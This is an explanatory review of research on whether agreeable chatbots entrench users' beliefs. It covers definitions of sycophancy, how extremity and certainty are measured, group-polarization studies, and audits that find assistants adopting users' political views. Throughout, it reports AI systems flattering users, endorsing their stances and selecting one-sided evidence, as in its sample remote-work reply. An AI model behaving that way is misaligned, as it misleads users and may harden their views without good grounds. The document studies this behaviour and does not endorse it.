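# Whether chatbots entrench users' beliefs by echoing them back

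## The question and how belief entrenchment is measured

Current chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer typed messages in ordinary language using large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. People use them to look things up, draft letters and talk through what they think. When a user states an opinion, the chatbot often restates it more neatly and approves of it. Psychologists have long found that when people who lean the same way discuss an issue, their average view moves further in that direction, an effect called group polarization. The worry is that an agreeable chatbot does something similar to one person alone. Most of the experiments on whether this happens date from 2025 and 2026, and their results conflict.

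Suppose a user writes that remote work is bad for young employees because nobody learns a trade from a video call. The assistant calls this a perceptive point and says that people learn many professional skills by overhearing and imitating colleagues, which they can't do at home. It adds that junior staff get less informal feedback when they work remotely, and that managers tend to promote the people they see. Then it asks whether the user has noticed this at their own company.

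The reply restates the user's view, approves of it, and adds new arguments for it. The restatement and approval together make an affirming paraphrase, which the assistant could have given without the arguments. The restatement adds no information about remote work. The approval may add a little, since a user who considers the assistant a competent judge can take its agreement as a sign that they don't need to reconsider. The points about feedback and promotion are evidence, if true, but they all support the user's view.

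Experiments support this distinction. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that one-sided facts hardened users' views in agreeable chats, while validation made the chats enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, scored supporting arguments, agreement and flattery separately. The arguments best predicted how people's choices shifted, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Neither study isolated the effect of restatement alone. The closing question in the remote-work reply works differently, by prompting the user to say more in favor of the same view, which the assistant can then approve.

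### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or take the side of the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Validating a correct claim is helpful, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out, so nobody can score a reply as sycophantic without knowing whether the user was right. That is easy to check for arithmetic but harder for the remote-work claim, which is partly true, varies from firm to firm, and includes a value judgement.

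Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of what users did in personal conflicts, support for their existing political views, and failure to question how they framed a situation. Each has to be measured against a different standard. Agreement with false claims can be checked against the facts. For personal conduct, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used other people's judgement as the standard, and found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. To measure sycophancy when there is no known right answer, Conlon and Schwardmann compared conversations about the same decision with users leaning each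 way, and checked whether a given argument came up more often when it suited the user. The argument's merits are the same in both cases, so a difference suggests that the user's leaning influenced the chatbot.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) give the fullest classification of these behaviours in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a review of 70 papers. They sorted the papers by whether the replies studied favour the user's position or the user as a person, and whether they do so openly or indirectly. The numbers are counts of papers, and one paper can appear in several cells.

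| What the reply favours | Openly | Indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | Drops a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| Opinions and values | Endorses the user's stance (30) | Picks evidence or framing that suits the user's leaning (16) |
| Traits and abilities | Praises the user or their work (12) | Defers, or lowers the standard (1) |
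| Feelings | Endorses an emotional reaction, warranted or not (11) | Leaves out feedback that might hurt (5) |

The remote-work reply belongs in both cells of the opinions row because it endorses the view and leaves out every argument for working from home. Other schemes exist. For example, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sorts sycophancy by target, mechanism and severity.

Models can rank differently depending on which behaviour a test measures. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which pushes back on a model's factual answers, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice. Both results can be right, since a model may be sycophantic about facts but not in personal advice, or the reverse. The wording of a test also affects its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which phrasing the user's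 input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured level of sycophancy.

Specialists don't agree on what counts as sycophancy either. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94.3% called it a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about how sycophantic each of 24 described behaviours was. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They did rate indirect support for a user's position, such as selective evidence, about as sycophantic as open agreement. This finding is useful for studying entrenchment because selective evidence also seems to be the part of a reply that affects people's views most.

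Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, took another approach, having 877 people across three samples read conversations and rate the chatbot. The resulting scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement (whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed or questioned assumptions), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The scale needs no correct answer, so it can be used for moral dilemmas and relationship problems. But it measures how agreeable a reply looks, not whether the agreement was warranted, so a chatbot that agrees with a user who happens to be right will also score high.

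### Extremity, certainty and resistance

A prior belief becomes entrenched when it grows more extreme, more certain or harder to revise. These are separate measures, and one can rise while another falls.

Attitude extremity is the distance of a person's answer from the midpoint of the scale. On a 7-point scale the midpoint is 4, so an answer *x* has extremity |*x* − 4|. Certainty is how sure the person says they are, whatever their answer. Suppose the remote-work user is asked before and after the chat whether remote work harms young employees. They answer 5 both times, but their certainty rises from 3 to 6 out of 7. Their extremity stays at 1, so a questionnaire that measured only the opinion would have shown no effect.

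A second user might go from 5 to 7 while their certainty stays at 3, becoming much more extreme but no more certain. A third might go from 5 to 3. That person has changed sides, but their extremity is 1 both times, so a study needs to report direction as well as extremity, or it can miss the change.

Persuasion researchers have long known that people can become more or less certain of an opinion without changing it. Rucker, Tormala and colleagues (2014), in *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, define certainty as the sense that one's attitude is correct or valid, and note that equally extreme attitudes can be held with different degrees of certainty. In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023) had students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients read the same message against it. They told some students that the message's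 arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Among students who were then told that they had refuted the message well, those told the arguments were strong reported a certainty of 7.01 on a 9-point scale, compared with 6.12 for those told they were weak. The two groups' attitudes, at 6.62 and 6.20, did not differ significantly.

In *Unpacking attitude certainty*, Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) divided certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is right. Repeatedly expressing an attitude raised clarity, and hearing that others shared it raised correctness. A conversation with an agreeable chatbot offers both, at least on the surface, because the user states the view several times and gets agreement each time. It could therefore raise certainty without any new arguments. The experiments were run long before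 such chatbots existed, so they could not test whether people treat a program's agreement the way they treat agreement from their peers.

It also matters which belief the person is certain of. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who consulted an ordinary chatbot became more confident in their final decisions, while the decisions of people who initially leaned opposite ways moved closer together. Someone who goes from 6 to 5 and feels surer of the 5 has gained certainty, but it would be odd to say their prior belief had hardened.

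Resistance to revision is the hardest of the three to measure, because the researcher has to present a counterargument after the chat and see how far the person moves. Two users may give the same answers before the objection, with a position of 5 and a certainty of 5, but the same objection may move one to 3 and leave the other at 5. Resistance also differs from persistence, as Rucker and colleagues point out, since an opinion that nobody attacks may last for years and then be abandoned at the first challenge.

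Measuring certainty instead of adding a stage to test resistance often works, but it can mislead when attitudes are ambivalent. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008), in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, found that raising certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion but made ambivalent ones less resistant. If a chatbot makes a user surer of a mixed view of remote work, that user might be easier to persuade afterwards.

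### The comparison group

An experiment that compares only an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one cannot show whether agreement raised users' certainty or disagreement lowered it. Suppose people report an average certainty of 5.0 after talking to the agreeing chatbot and 4.4 after talking to the disagreeing one. If people who had no chat also average 5.0, the agreeing chatbot had no effect and the disagreeing one lowered certainty by 0.6. If they average 4.4, the agreeing chatbot raised certainty by 0.6 and the disagreeing one had no effect.

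In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than those who used a challenging one, but no more certain than those who used a neutral one. If the challenging chatbot had been the only comparison, the study would have seemed to show that affirmation makes people more certain. Because models tend to agree by default, the researchers made the neutral chatbot by running each reply through a second pass that removed validating language. Another group used no AI, but its members completed only the first and last surveys, so they gave no ratings to compare with the certainty ratings taken after each conversation.

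An ordinary chatbot, given no instruction to agree or disagree, already tends to favour the user's view, which makes it a biased baseline for studying instructed sycophancy, where experimenters tell the chatbot to support the user. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, and every one raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that unmodified chatbots behaved indistinguishably from chatbots instructed to supply confirming evidence. If they had compared only those two, they might have concluded that sycophancy makes no difference.

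Web search is a more practical comparison because many users would otherwise have searched the web. *Search or Chat?* (2026) assigned people to learn about debated topics with either a search engine or a chatbot, and was designed to compare how much their arguments expanded and how critically they reasoned. This comparison can help a user choose between the tools, but it can't show whether either one entrenched beliefs, because people also search for what they already believe, and equal results could mean that both tools had an effect or that neither did.

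Researchers need a no-chat control group to tell whether talking to the assistant changed anything. This group answers the same questions without discussing the topic with a chatbot. Some researchers have the group talk to a chatbot about something else, which keeps the experience of chatting constant. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes a group in the work of Rathje and colleagues that discussed owning dogs and cats. Comparing the same people's answers before and after a chat is not enough, because answers drift when people are asked the same question twice, and anyone who starts at the top of the scale can only stay there or move down.

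A small experiment shows how the apparent effect of a reinforcing chatbot can depend on what it is compared with. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection with a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or gave both sides. The share who changed their stated position was 33% with the reinforcing chatbot, 59% with the opposing one and 31% with the balanced one. The reinforcing chatbot seems to make people less likely to change their position when compared with the opposing one, though with groups this small the difference was not significant. It seems to have no effect when compared with the balanced one. Every participant chatted with a bot, so we can't tell how many would have changed their position anyway. The study also recorded positions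 only as for, against or unclear, so a mild supporter who became a fervent one counted as unchanged.

Averages can hide entrenchment too. If half a group stands at 5 and half at 3, the mean is 4; if everyone hardens, to 6 and 2, the mean is still 4. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore track the gap between people who start out leaning opposite ways, and compare it with the same gap in a no-chat control:

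change in gap = (*U*chat − *D*chat) − (*U*control − *D*control)

*U* is the average final answer of people who first leaned up the scale, and *D* is the average for those who first leaned down. A positive result means divergence and a negative one means convergence. If the gap between *U* and *D* is 3.0 points without a chat and 2.4 with one, the chat produced convergence of 0.6, even if everybody stayed on their own side of the midpoint. In the study's data, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic left the two groups further apart than an ordinary chatbot did, but about as far apart as no chat did. Without the no-chat comparison, this would have looked like evidence that sycophancy drives people to extremes.

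## Affirming replies compared with like-minded group discussion

Members of a like-minded group can become more extreme by hearing new arguments, learning where the others stand, and repeating their own views to people who agree. An agreeable chatbot can provide only some of these experiences, so we can apply the research on groups to chatbots only if we know which parts of a discussion make people more extreme.

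### How like-minded groups shift

Research on group polarization began with decisions about risk. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, gave male management students 12 dilemmas. In one, a person with a secure job for life could join a new company with an uncertain future, and the students gave the lowest chance of the company succeeding that would make the move worthwhile. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered alone again. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that 12 of the 13 groups moved toward taking more risk. The private answers afterwards were also riskier on average, with 39% becoming riskier, 16% becoming more cautious and 45% staying the same.

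Other dilemmas made groups more cautious, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. According to Brauer, Judd and Gliner's 1995 paper, *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Myers and Arenson showed in 1972 that groups move further in whichever direction they already lean. Discussion had the same effect on attitudes in a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni. French students tended to like President de Gaulle and dislike Americans, and after discussing them they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* gives the sample as 140 male secondary school students. Myers and Bishop found in 1970 that when people discussed race with others who shared their attitudes, the gap between more and less prejudiced groups widened. By 1995, Brauer and colleagues counted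 more than 200 studies in which discussion polarized people who started with the same inclination.

Group polarization also depends on the kind of question. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) describes it as typical of issues that call for judgement, as opposed to mathematics problems and others with a demonstrably correct answer. Yet Sunstein cites polarization over obscure facts, such as how far below sea level Sodom lay. The two accounts are consistent if polarization depends on whether anyone in the group can show that an answer is right. Nobody can do that in a conversation for most opinions that people bring to a chatbot, including the view that remote work harms young employees.

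### Arguments, comparison and identity

According to persuasive arguments theory, groups polarize because their members know different arguments for the same view. Suppose three colleagues think that remote work harms young employees. For simplicity, each starts at 4, the midpoint of a 7-point scale, then adds a point for every argument they know for the claim and subtracts one for every argument they know against it.

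| | Arguments for | Arguments against | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Less informal feedback; less overhearing of colleagues | Cheaper housing | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 |
| Ben | Less overhearing of colleagues; fewer promotions | Cheaper housing | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 |
| Carla | Fewer promotions; more loneliness | Cheaper housing | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 |
| Each of them after the discussion | All four | Cheaper housing | 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 |

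All three colleagues went from 5 to 7, even though nobody lied or pressured anyone and each of them learned something. Between them, they knew four different arguments for the claim and only one against it. If all three had arrived with the same two arguments and the same objection, they would have stayed at 5, however long they talked.

Dan then joins the group. He knows three other arguments against the claim and none for it, so he starts at 1. The four of them together know four arguments on each side, so the same process that moved the like-minded group to the end of the scale now moves everyone to 4, the middle.

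Real people don't weigh every argument equally or keep them all in mind. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (2017) describes a model by Mäs and Flache in which an attitude is a weighted combination of arguments for and against. The weights reflect a person's limited capacity to process all the arguments at once. In a model of this kind, someone can become more extreme without learning anything new. For example, Ana goes from 5 to 6 if she stops thinking about cheaper housing.

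The theory has good experimental support. Brauer and colleagues cite studies in which people became more extreme after receiving new arguments, even though they never learned what the other members thought. The number of arguments and the side they favoured also predicted the size of the shift. *Making better decisions in groups* points out that strengthening a weak preference after hearing new arguments for it may be rational.

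According to social comparison theory, people shift because they learn each other's positions. Many people like to think of themselves as a little ahead of the average in whatever direction their group admires. A manager who prides herself on caring about junior staff might choose 5, discover that her colleagues are also at 5, and move to 6. This can happen without anyone giving a reason for their answer. In experiments that Sunstein describes, people who only saw the others' answers shifted about half as far as people who discussed the question. Sunstein notes that this doesn't prove the theory, because other people's answers are also information. If everyone else is more worried about remote work than you are, they may know something you don't.

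Most reviewers accept both explanations, social comparison and persuasive arguments. Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis concluded that both operate and that arguments usually have the larger effect. The dispute was sharper in the 1970s, when Sanders and Baron proposed that comparison motivates people to shift their views and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur (1977), in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, replied that arguments alone were enough to explain the shift.

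In a group split evenly between two camps, social comparison should push the camps apart, while exchanging arguments should bring them together. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with such groups, involving 455 undergraduates. The camps converged strongly. The usual group polarization also appeared, but was small by comparison. This suggests that arguments are the stronger influence, at least when people hear both sides.

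Another possible explanation is group identity. Sunstein summarises the self-categorization theory of John Turner and colleagues, in which people who see themselves as members of a group adopt what they take to be its typical position. When a group leans one way, the position that seems typical is more extreme than its members' average, so conforming makes them more extreme. Sunstein thinks this account overlaps heavily with the other two, but it highlights conditions that matter in experiments. Groups polarize more when their members feel a sense of similarity and common fate, or when a rival group is present, and people shift less when the members urging them on are unfriendly. *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement* applies the idea to conflict between camps, which become more extreme partly by distinguishing themselves from each other.

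None of these accounts reliably predicts when a like-minded group's views will stay the same. Read strictly, both main theories imply that a group should polarize whenever its members lean the same way and hold different supporting arguments, or share a norm that favours one side. Groups also feel pressure to agree and to follow the majority, and according to *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017), theorists never worked out how these pressures combine with the effects of arguments and norms. So even if a chatbot reproduced every feature of a group discussion, we couldn't be sure that its users would polarize.

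### Repeating a view and hearing it back

The main theories deal with what people hear in a discussion, but people also tend to repeat their own views. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, tested whether repeating a view is enough to make it more extreme.

In their first experiment, 150 students gave their opinions on issues such as abortion rights and nuclear power. They answered about each issue zero, one, three or five times, then marked their positions on a 29-point scale. Half the students had given their earlier answers by choosing between two words, such as "good" and "bad", and their final positions were more extreme on the issues they had answered about more often. The other half had answered on 9-point scales, and repetition had no visible effect on their final positions. The psychologists suspected that these students roughly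 remembered the numbers they had circled and stuck to them.

The choice between two words might have forced neutral students to take a side, so in the second experiment 61 students spoke their opinions aloud in their own words as issues came up on a screen. The instructions told them that having no strong feeling was fine, and nobody replied to them. On an extremity scale from 0 to 14, they averaged 7.98 on issues they hadn't spoken about, 7.78 after speaking once, 8.20 after three times and 9.08 after five.

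A user who types opinions to a chatbot is much like these speakers, so repetition might harden the user's view a little whatever the chatbot replies. The 9-point result also suggests a problem for chatbot experiments, most of which ask people to rate their opinion on a scale before the chat. If people remember that rating and stick to it, the experiment will underestimate the effect of repetition on users who never rated their opinion.

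The reason repetition would do this is less clear. People may think more about whatever fits their overall opinion and less about whatever doesn't, much as Ana moved from 5 to 6 by forgetting about housing. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact*, considered the possibility that repetition only makes people more confident, and that they express this by marking a more extreme point on a scale whose points have no clear meaning. In that case, the more extreme answers would reflect greater certainty rather than more extreme opinions.

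In ordinary groups it is almost impossible to separate the effects of talking and listening, because people do both on the same topics. Brauer and colleagues separated them with a strict schedule. They formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues, and had the students meet in pairs, 15 times each. At every meeting, each student spoke for up to 30 seconds on an issue named on a slip of paper while the other listened without replying. Students spoke about a given issue between zero and six times, and this number was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it.

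The final questionnaire again measured extremity from 0 to 14. Stating a view added 0.09 points to a student's score each time. Hearing someone else's view added 0.05 points each time, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Each additional person a student heard from added more, at 0.21 points, although this estimate just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

The researchers then transcribed the conversations of 16 groups, those in which repetition had made the most difference and those in which it had made the least. Repetition had a stronger effect in groups whose members took up each other's arguments (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation was 0.57 for listeners who later used the speaker's argument and 0.47 for speakers who used a listener's. These correlations are probably larger than they would have been across all 35 groups, because the researchers compared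 only the extremes. The researchers had not expected this pattern, which gave them a hypothesis to test.

Their second experiment is the closest human parallel to an affirming paraphrase. Forty-six groups of three students talked fairly freely for 16 minutes about issues they agreed on. In half the groups, the researchers secretly asked one member to repeat or rephrase the other two's arguments as often as possible, and suggested openings such as "I agree with Andy that we should". In the other half, they asked that member to react as little as possible and to avoid even a brief "Good point!"

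When one member echoed the others, each statement of a view made it 0.44 points more extreme. When that member refrained from echoing, the increase was 0.14 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two increases was not significant with all groups included, but it became significant (0.51 versus 0.14) when the researchers excluded one group whose members had almost nothing to say about any issue.

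This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that affirming paraphrases entrench beliefs. Views became more extreme across the experiment, from 8.36 to 8.85, and the size of that shift did not differ reliably between groups with an echoing member and groups without one. The echo changed which opinions hardened, with people who had an echoing partner hardening most on the issues they themselves had talked about most. The experiment doesn't establish that they ended up more extreme overall than they would have with a less responsive partner.

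The comparison also can't separate the effect of restating arguments from the effect of approving of them, because the echoing member did both and the other kind of member did neither. And someone who pointedly ignores what everyone says is not a neutral partner. Brauer and colleagues mention that the missing feedback may have weakened the normal effect of repetition. A study that compares an agreeing chatbot only with a cold or disagreeing one has the same baseline problem.

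They offer three reasons why hearing your own argument from someone else might harden your view. It may make the argument easier to remember, it may make you feel responsible for the argument, or you may take it as a sign that the argument is good. They think the last is the most plausible, though they didn't test it. A chatbot can make an argument easier to remember, often by wording it better than the user did. Few users are likely to feel responsible for persuading a chatbot. A chatbot's approval should also do little to convince users that their argument is good if they realise that the chatbot would have approved of the opposite argument too.

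### Approval and listening between two people

Paraphrase may also lead people to state more opinions. In an experiment that Verplanck reported in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, 17 students held conversations of at least half an hour with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who didn't know they were taking part in research. The topics included vacations, Marxism and Liberace. With most of the speakers, the student spent the first ten minutes only counting statements, including opinions that began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe". For the next ten minutes the student either agreed with each of these opinions or repeated it in other words, and for the last ten either disagreed or said nothing.

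The median share of opinions in these speakers' statements was 32% at first, 56% while the student was agreeing or paraphrasing, and 33% afterwards. With the remaining speakers, the student agreed, then fell silent, then agreed again, and the share of opinions fell during the silence and rose when agreement resumed. All 24 speakers stated opinions at a higher rate when the student agreed or paraphrased. Agreement and paraphrase did not differ significantly in their typical effect, but the effect of paraphrase varied much more, from almost no change in one speaker's rate to a more than elevenfold increase in another's.

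Verplanck measured how often people stated opinions and did not check whether the opinions changed. But together with the work of Downing and colleagues, the experiment suggests how an affirming paraphrase with no new argument might still entrench a belief. The paraphrase encourages the user to state the view again, and each restatement makes the view slightly more extreme.

There are good reasons to doubt the first step. Verplanck's students knew what they were supposed to find, decided for themselves what counted as an opinion, and counted opinions while they talked. Only one of them used a tape recorder. In *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research*, Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues (1966) had 19 experimenters try to increase how often 60 women used the words "I" and "we". They first led each experimenter to expect either success or failure, and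 to want one or the other. The experimenters who both expected and wanted success got a significant effect, but so did those who neither expected nor wanted it. Whatever the explanation, the outcome depended on what the experimenters expected and wanted. A test with a chatbot would be much better controlled, because researchers could fix the form of its replies in advance and have the opinions counted by people who don't know the condition.

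Hildum and Brown reported in 1956 that interviewers who said "good" after answers on one side of an issue got more answers on that side. Insko found in 1965 that such an effect could carry over to a questionnaire people filled in later, when they had no interviewer to please. These results suggest that approval can change the opinions people express, and perhaps their actual beliefs.

The word "good" may work as a reward, but people also take it as a sign of the speaker's own view. In an experiment reported in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes*, Ostrom and Goldstein had a male interviewer question students about pay television and say "good" whenever they gave an answer on one side of the issue. The students judged him to be more favourable to pay television when he had approved favourable answers than when he had approved unfavourable ones, even if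 they had already seen a form on which he appeared to state his own view.

People probably also take a chatbot's approval as a sign that it agrees with them. Insko and Cialdini had proposed that people shift their views because they like the interviewer and discover that the interviewer's view differs from their own. If so, approval should move people toward a position they don't yet hold. A user whose chatbot simply echoes them sees no difference, so this explanation gives no reason to expect that user to go from 5 to 7, although hearing that someone else agrees might make them surer of the 5.

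Research on "saying is believing" is often cited alongside these studies, but it fits chatbots less well. Higgins and Rholes found in 1978 that people who described a person to a listener slanted the description to suit the listener's attitude, and later came to see the person more as they had described him. In that experiment the speaker adapted to the listener, whereas an agreeable chatbot adapts to the user. Users who tailored their messages to what they thought the chatbot wanted to hear might come to believe what they wrote, but they would be adopting the chatbot's supposed view, not an exaggerated version of their own.

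A sympathetic response can also moderate people's views. Guy Itzchakov and colleagues have found that speakers tend to end up with less extreme attitudes when their listener is attentive and doesn't judge them, apparently because they feel safe enough to notice where their own views conflict. An attentive listener may well repeat what the speaker says to check that they have understood it. In writing, such a reply can look very much like an affirming paraphrase without the approval.

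Exaggerated agreement can make people's views more moderate. Hameiri and colleagues reported in 2014 that Israelis became more open to compromise after watching video clips that took their own beliefs about the conflict with the Palestinians to absurd conclusions. The viewers could see where their beliefs led and backed away from them. Chatbots usually restate a view in its most reasonable form instead, so the user sees no absurd conclusion to reject.

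The listener's questions also make a difference. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fernbach and others, who found that people became less extreme about a policy when they had to explain step by step how it would work, but not when they only listed reasons for their position. The two requests can sound alike in a chat. "Why do you think remote work harms young employees?" invites a list of reasons, while "How does a new employee learn the job in an office, and what changes at home?" calls for an explanation, which the user may find they can't fully give.

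Li and colleagues tested a chatbot built on some of these ideas. They had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in text-chat groups of three. Before the discussions, the members of about a third of the groups each spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. It helped them put their view into words, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. The other participants either wrote answers to similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot users then had better discussions, according to scores from Gemma, the same language model that ran the chatbot. The improvement was modest, at 0.31 standard deviations over the video and 0.27 over writing alone, and clearest in groups whose members disagreed. The chatbot users also reported more empathy for people who disagreed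 with them. The study shows that a chatbot can spend a whole conversation on a user's opinion and leave the user more receptive to other people's opinions. It can't isolate the effect of neutral listening, because the chatbot also asked about opposing views.

### What an agreeable chatbot has in common with a group

The table compares a like-minded group with a chatbot that affirms whatever its user says.

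| Ingredient | Like-minded group | Affirming chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | Each member supplies a few | None in a bare paraphrase, but as many as the user wants if the replies add supporting points |
| Independent voices | Several people who formed their views separately | One, and its agreement depends on what the user said |
| Social comparison | Members learn where their peers stand | The user learns what the chatbot appears to think, but not what other people think |
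| Repetition | Members take turns, so each speaks part of the time | The user can restate the view at every turn and hear it back almost every time |
| Identity | Members often see each other as people of the same kind | Usually weak or absent |
| Audience | Peers whose good opinion matters | Usually nobody else is present |

New arguments have the best experimental support as a cause of group polarization, and they are also what a chatbot can most easily supply. Ana's colleagues knew two arguments that she didn't, while a chatbot can produce ten in a few seconds and choose them to fit what she has already said. If it offers arguments for only one side, they could have a stronger effect than the arguments she would hear in a group.

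A chatbot is a much weaker source of independent opinion than a like-minded group. When three colleagues separately conclude that remote work is bad for young staff, their agreement is some evidence for the claim. A chatbot's agreement adds no evidence if it would have agreed with the opposite claim too. The finding that the number of people mattered more than the number of statements suggests that people are sensitive to this difference, at least when they can see who is speaking. If so, twenty affirming replies from a chatbot should have less effect than agreement from a few people. But users may not treat the chatbot as a single voice. Someone who believes that its answers sum up what experts or most people think might give its agreement more weight than a friend's.

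Social comparison, identity and audience all depend on other people. A user alone with a chatbot has no peers to keep up with, no group position to live up to and nobody to impress, which should make a chat less polarizing than a group discussion. But the absence of other people also removes a restraint. When someone makes a wild claim in a group, even allies may express doubt, while an agreeable chatbot may simply help them phrase it.

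The repetition row is the hardest to judge. In group discussions, only some of what a person says is repeated back to them, and even the echoing member in Brauer's experiment had to divide their attention between two people. A chatbot can repeat every statement back, improved and with approval, for as long as the user continues. If hearing one's own argument repeated strengthens the effect of stating it, a chatbot provides far more of that repetition than any group could. But the human evidence rests largely on one experiment in which the overall shift was no larger, so the case that paraphrase alone entrenches beliefs is much weaker than the case that one-sided arguments do.

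### What experiments should find

These accounts make different predictions about three kinds of reply. Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning each user to one kind of reply or to a no-chat control group.

A bare paraphrase restates the user's view and adds nothing. If new arguments cause polarization, a paraphrase shouldn't change how extreme the view is. If repetition and validation matter, the view should become slightly more extreme, and more so for users who state it more often. Users might become more certain even if their views don't become more extreme, since they have put the view into words several times and met no objection. To test whether approval matters, the experiment would need one paraphrase that approves ("That's a perceptive point") and one that only checks understanding ("So you think juniors learn less at home").

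Any effect on extremity is likely to be small. If the estimates from Brauer's two experiments carried over to chatbots, stating a view five times would add between 0.1 and 0.5 points on a 7-point scale, depending on whether the estimate comes from the paired conversations or from the groups with an echoing member. If people's answers have a standard deviation of about one point, detecting the smaller effect reliably would take more than 1,500 people in each group. A null result from a few hundred users would therefore be weak evidence that bare paraphrase has no effect.

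A paraphrase followed by one-sided facts should have a larger effect, and its size should depend on what the user already knows. The experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which facts hardened views and validation mainly made the chat pleasant, fits this prediction. In a sharper test, users would first list every argument they can think of. The chatbot would then give some users supporting arguments missing from their lists, and give others only arguments they had already listed. According to persuasive arguments theory, only the first group should become more extreme. If the second group did too, then hearing familiar arguments from the chatbot would have an effect of its own.

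Balanced replies, which give arguments on both sides, should bring users who start on opposite sides closer together, as happened in the evenly split groups. The effect again depends on which arguments are new to the user. Someone who has read a lot for their own view and almost nothing against it will learn more from the opposing arguments, and should move toward the middle. Someone who knows the objections but has never thought much about why they hold their view could become more extreme. Users might also grow more certain while becoming less extreme, because they now believe they have heard both sides.

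## How far assistants adopt the user's view

An assistant can side with a user in several ways. Suppose a user thinks remote work harms young employees. The assistant may say that the user is right. It may adopt only the user's framing, discussing what young employees miss at home without deciding whether they lose more than they gain. Or it may select facts that support the user, mentioning that remote staff get less feedback but not that they can live somewhere cheaper. An assistant that declines to take a side can still choose its facts to suit the user, and one that disagrees may still argue in the user's terms. Researchers who measure only one of these behaviors can easily miss the others.

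### An early audit

Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, ran one of the first tests. They edited tweets about atheism, climate change, feminism and abortion into 333 plain statements of opinion, and gave each one to five language models without further instructions. Annotators marked whether each reply agreed, disagreed or did neither. On average the models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. The ratio ranged from 1.6 for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to 6.2 for a small version of Meta's Llama.

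All five models are now obsolete. Blenderbot and Godel often produced nonsense, and ChatGPT often replied that it had no opinion. The annotators agreed only moderately about which replies counted as agreement. Nehring and colleagues thought the models agreed because they had learned to continue text, and in most writing a sentence is more likely to agree with the previous one than to contradict it. Developers have since trained assistants much more heavily on people's preferences, which can also reward agreement.

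The audit can't distinguish a model that adopts the user's view from one that would have expressed it anyway. A model that always described climate change as a serious threat would agree with every user who said so, without adapting to any of them. The statements were also unbalanced, with 199 in favour of their topic and 134 against, and the models agreed more often with those in favour. Researchers have to keep the question fixed and change the user to detect adaptation directly, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

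### Simulated users who argue for their politics

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate users with five political identities, from far left to far right, and a sympathetic, curious or confrontational tone. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and with Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. They never named their ideology, but the positions they argued for made it fairly obvious. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward endorsing the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

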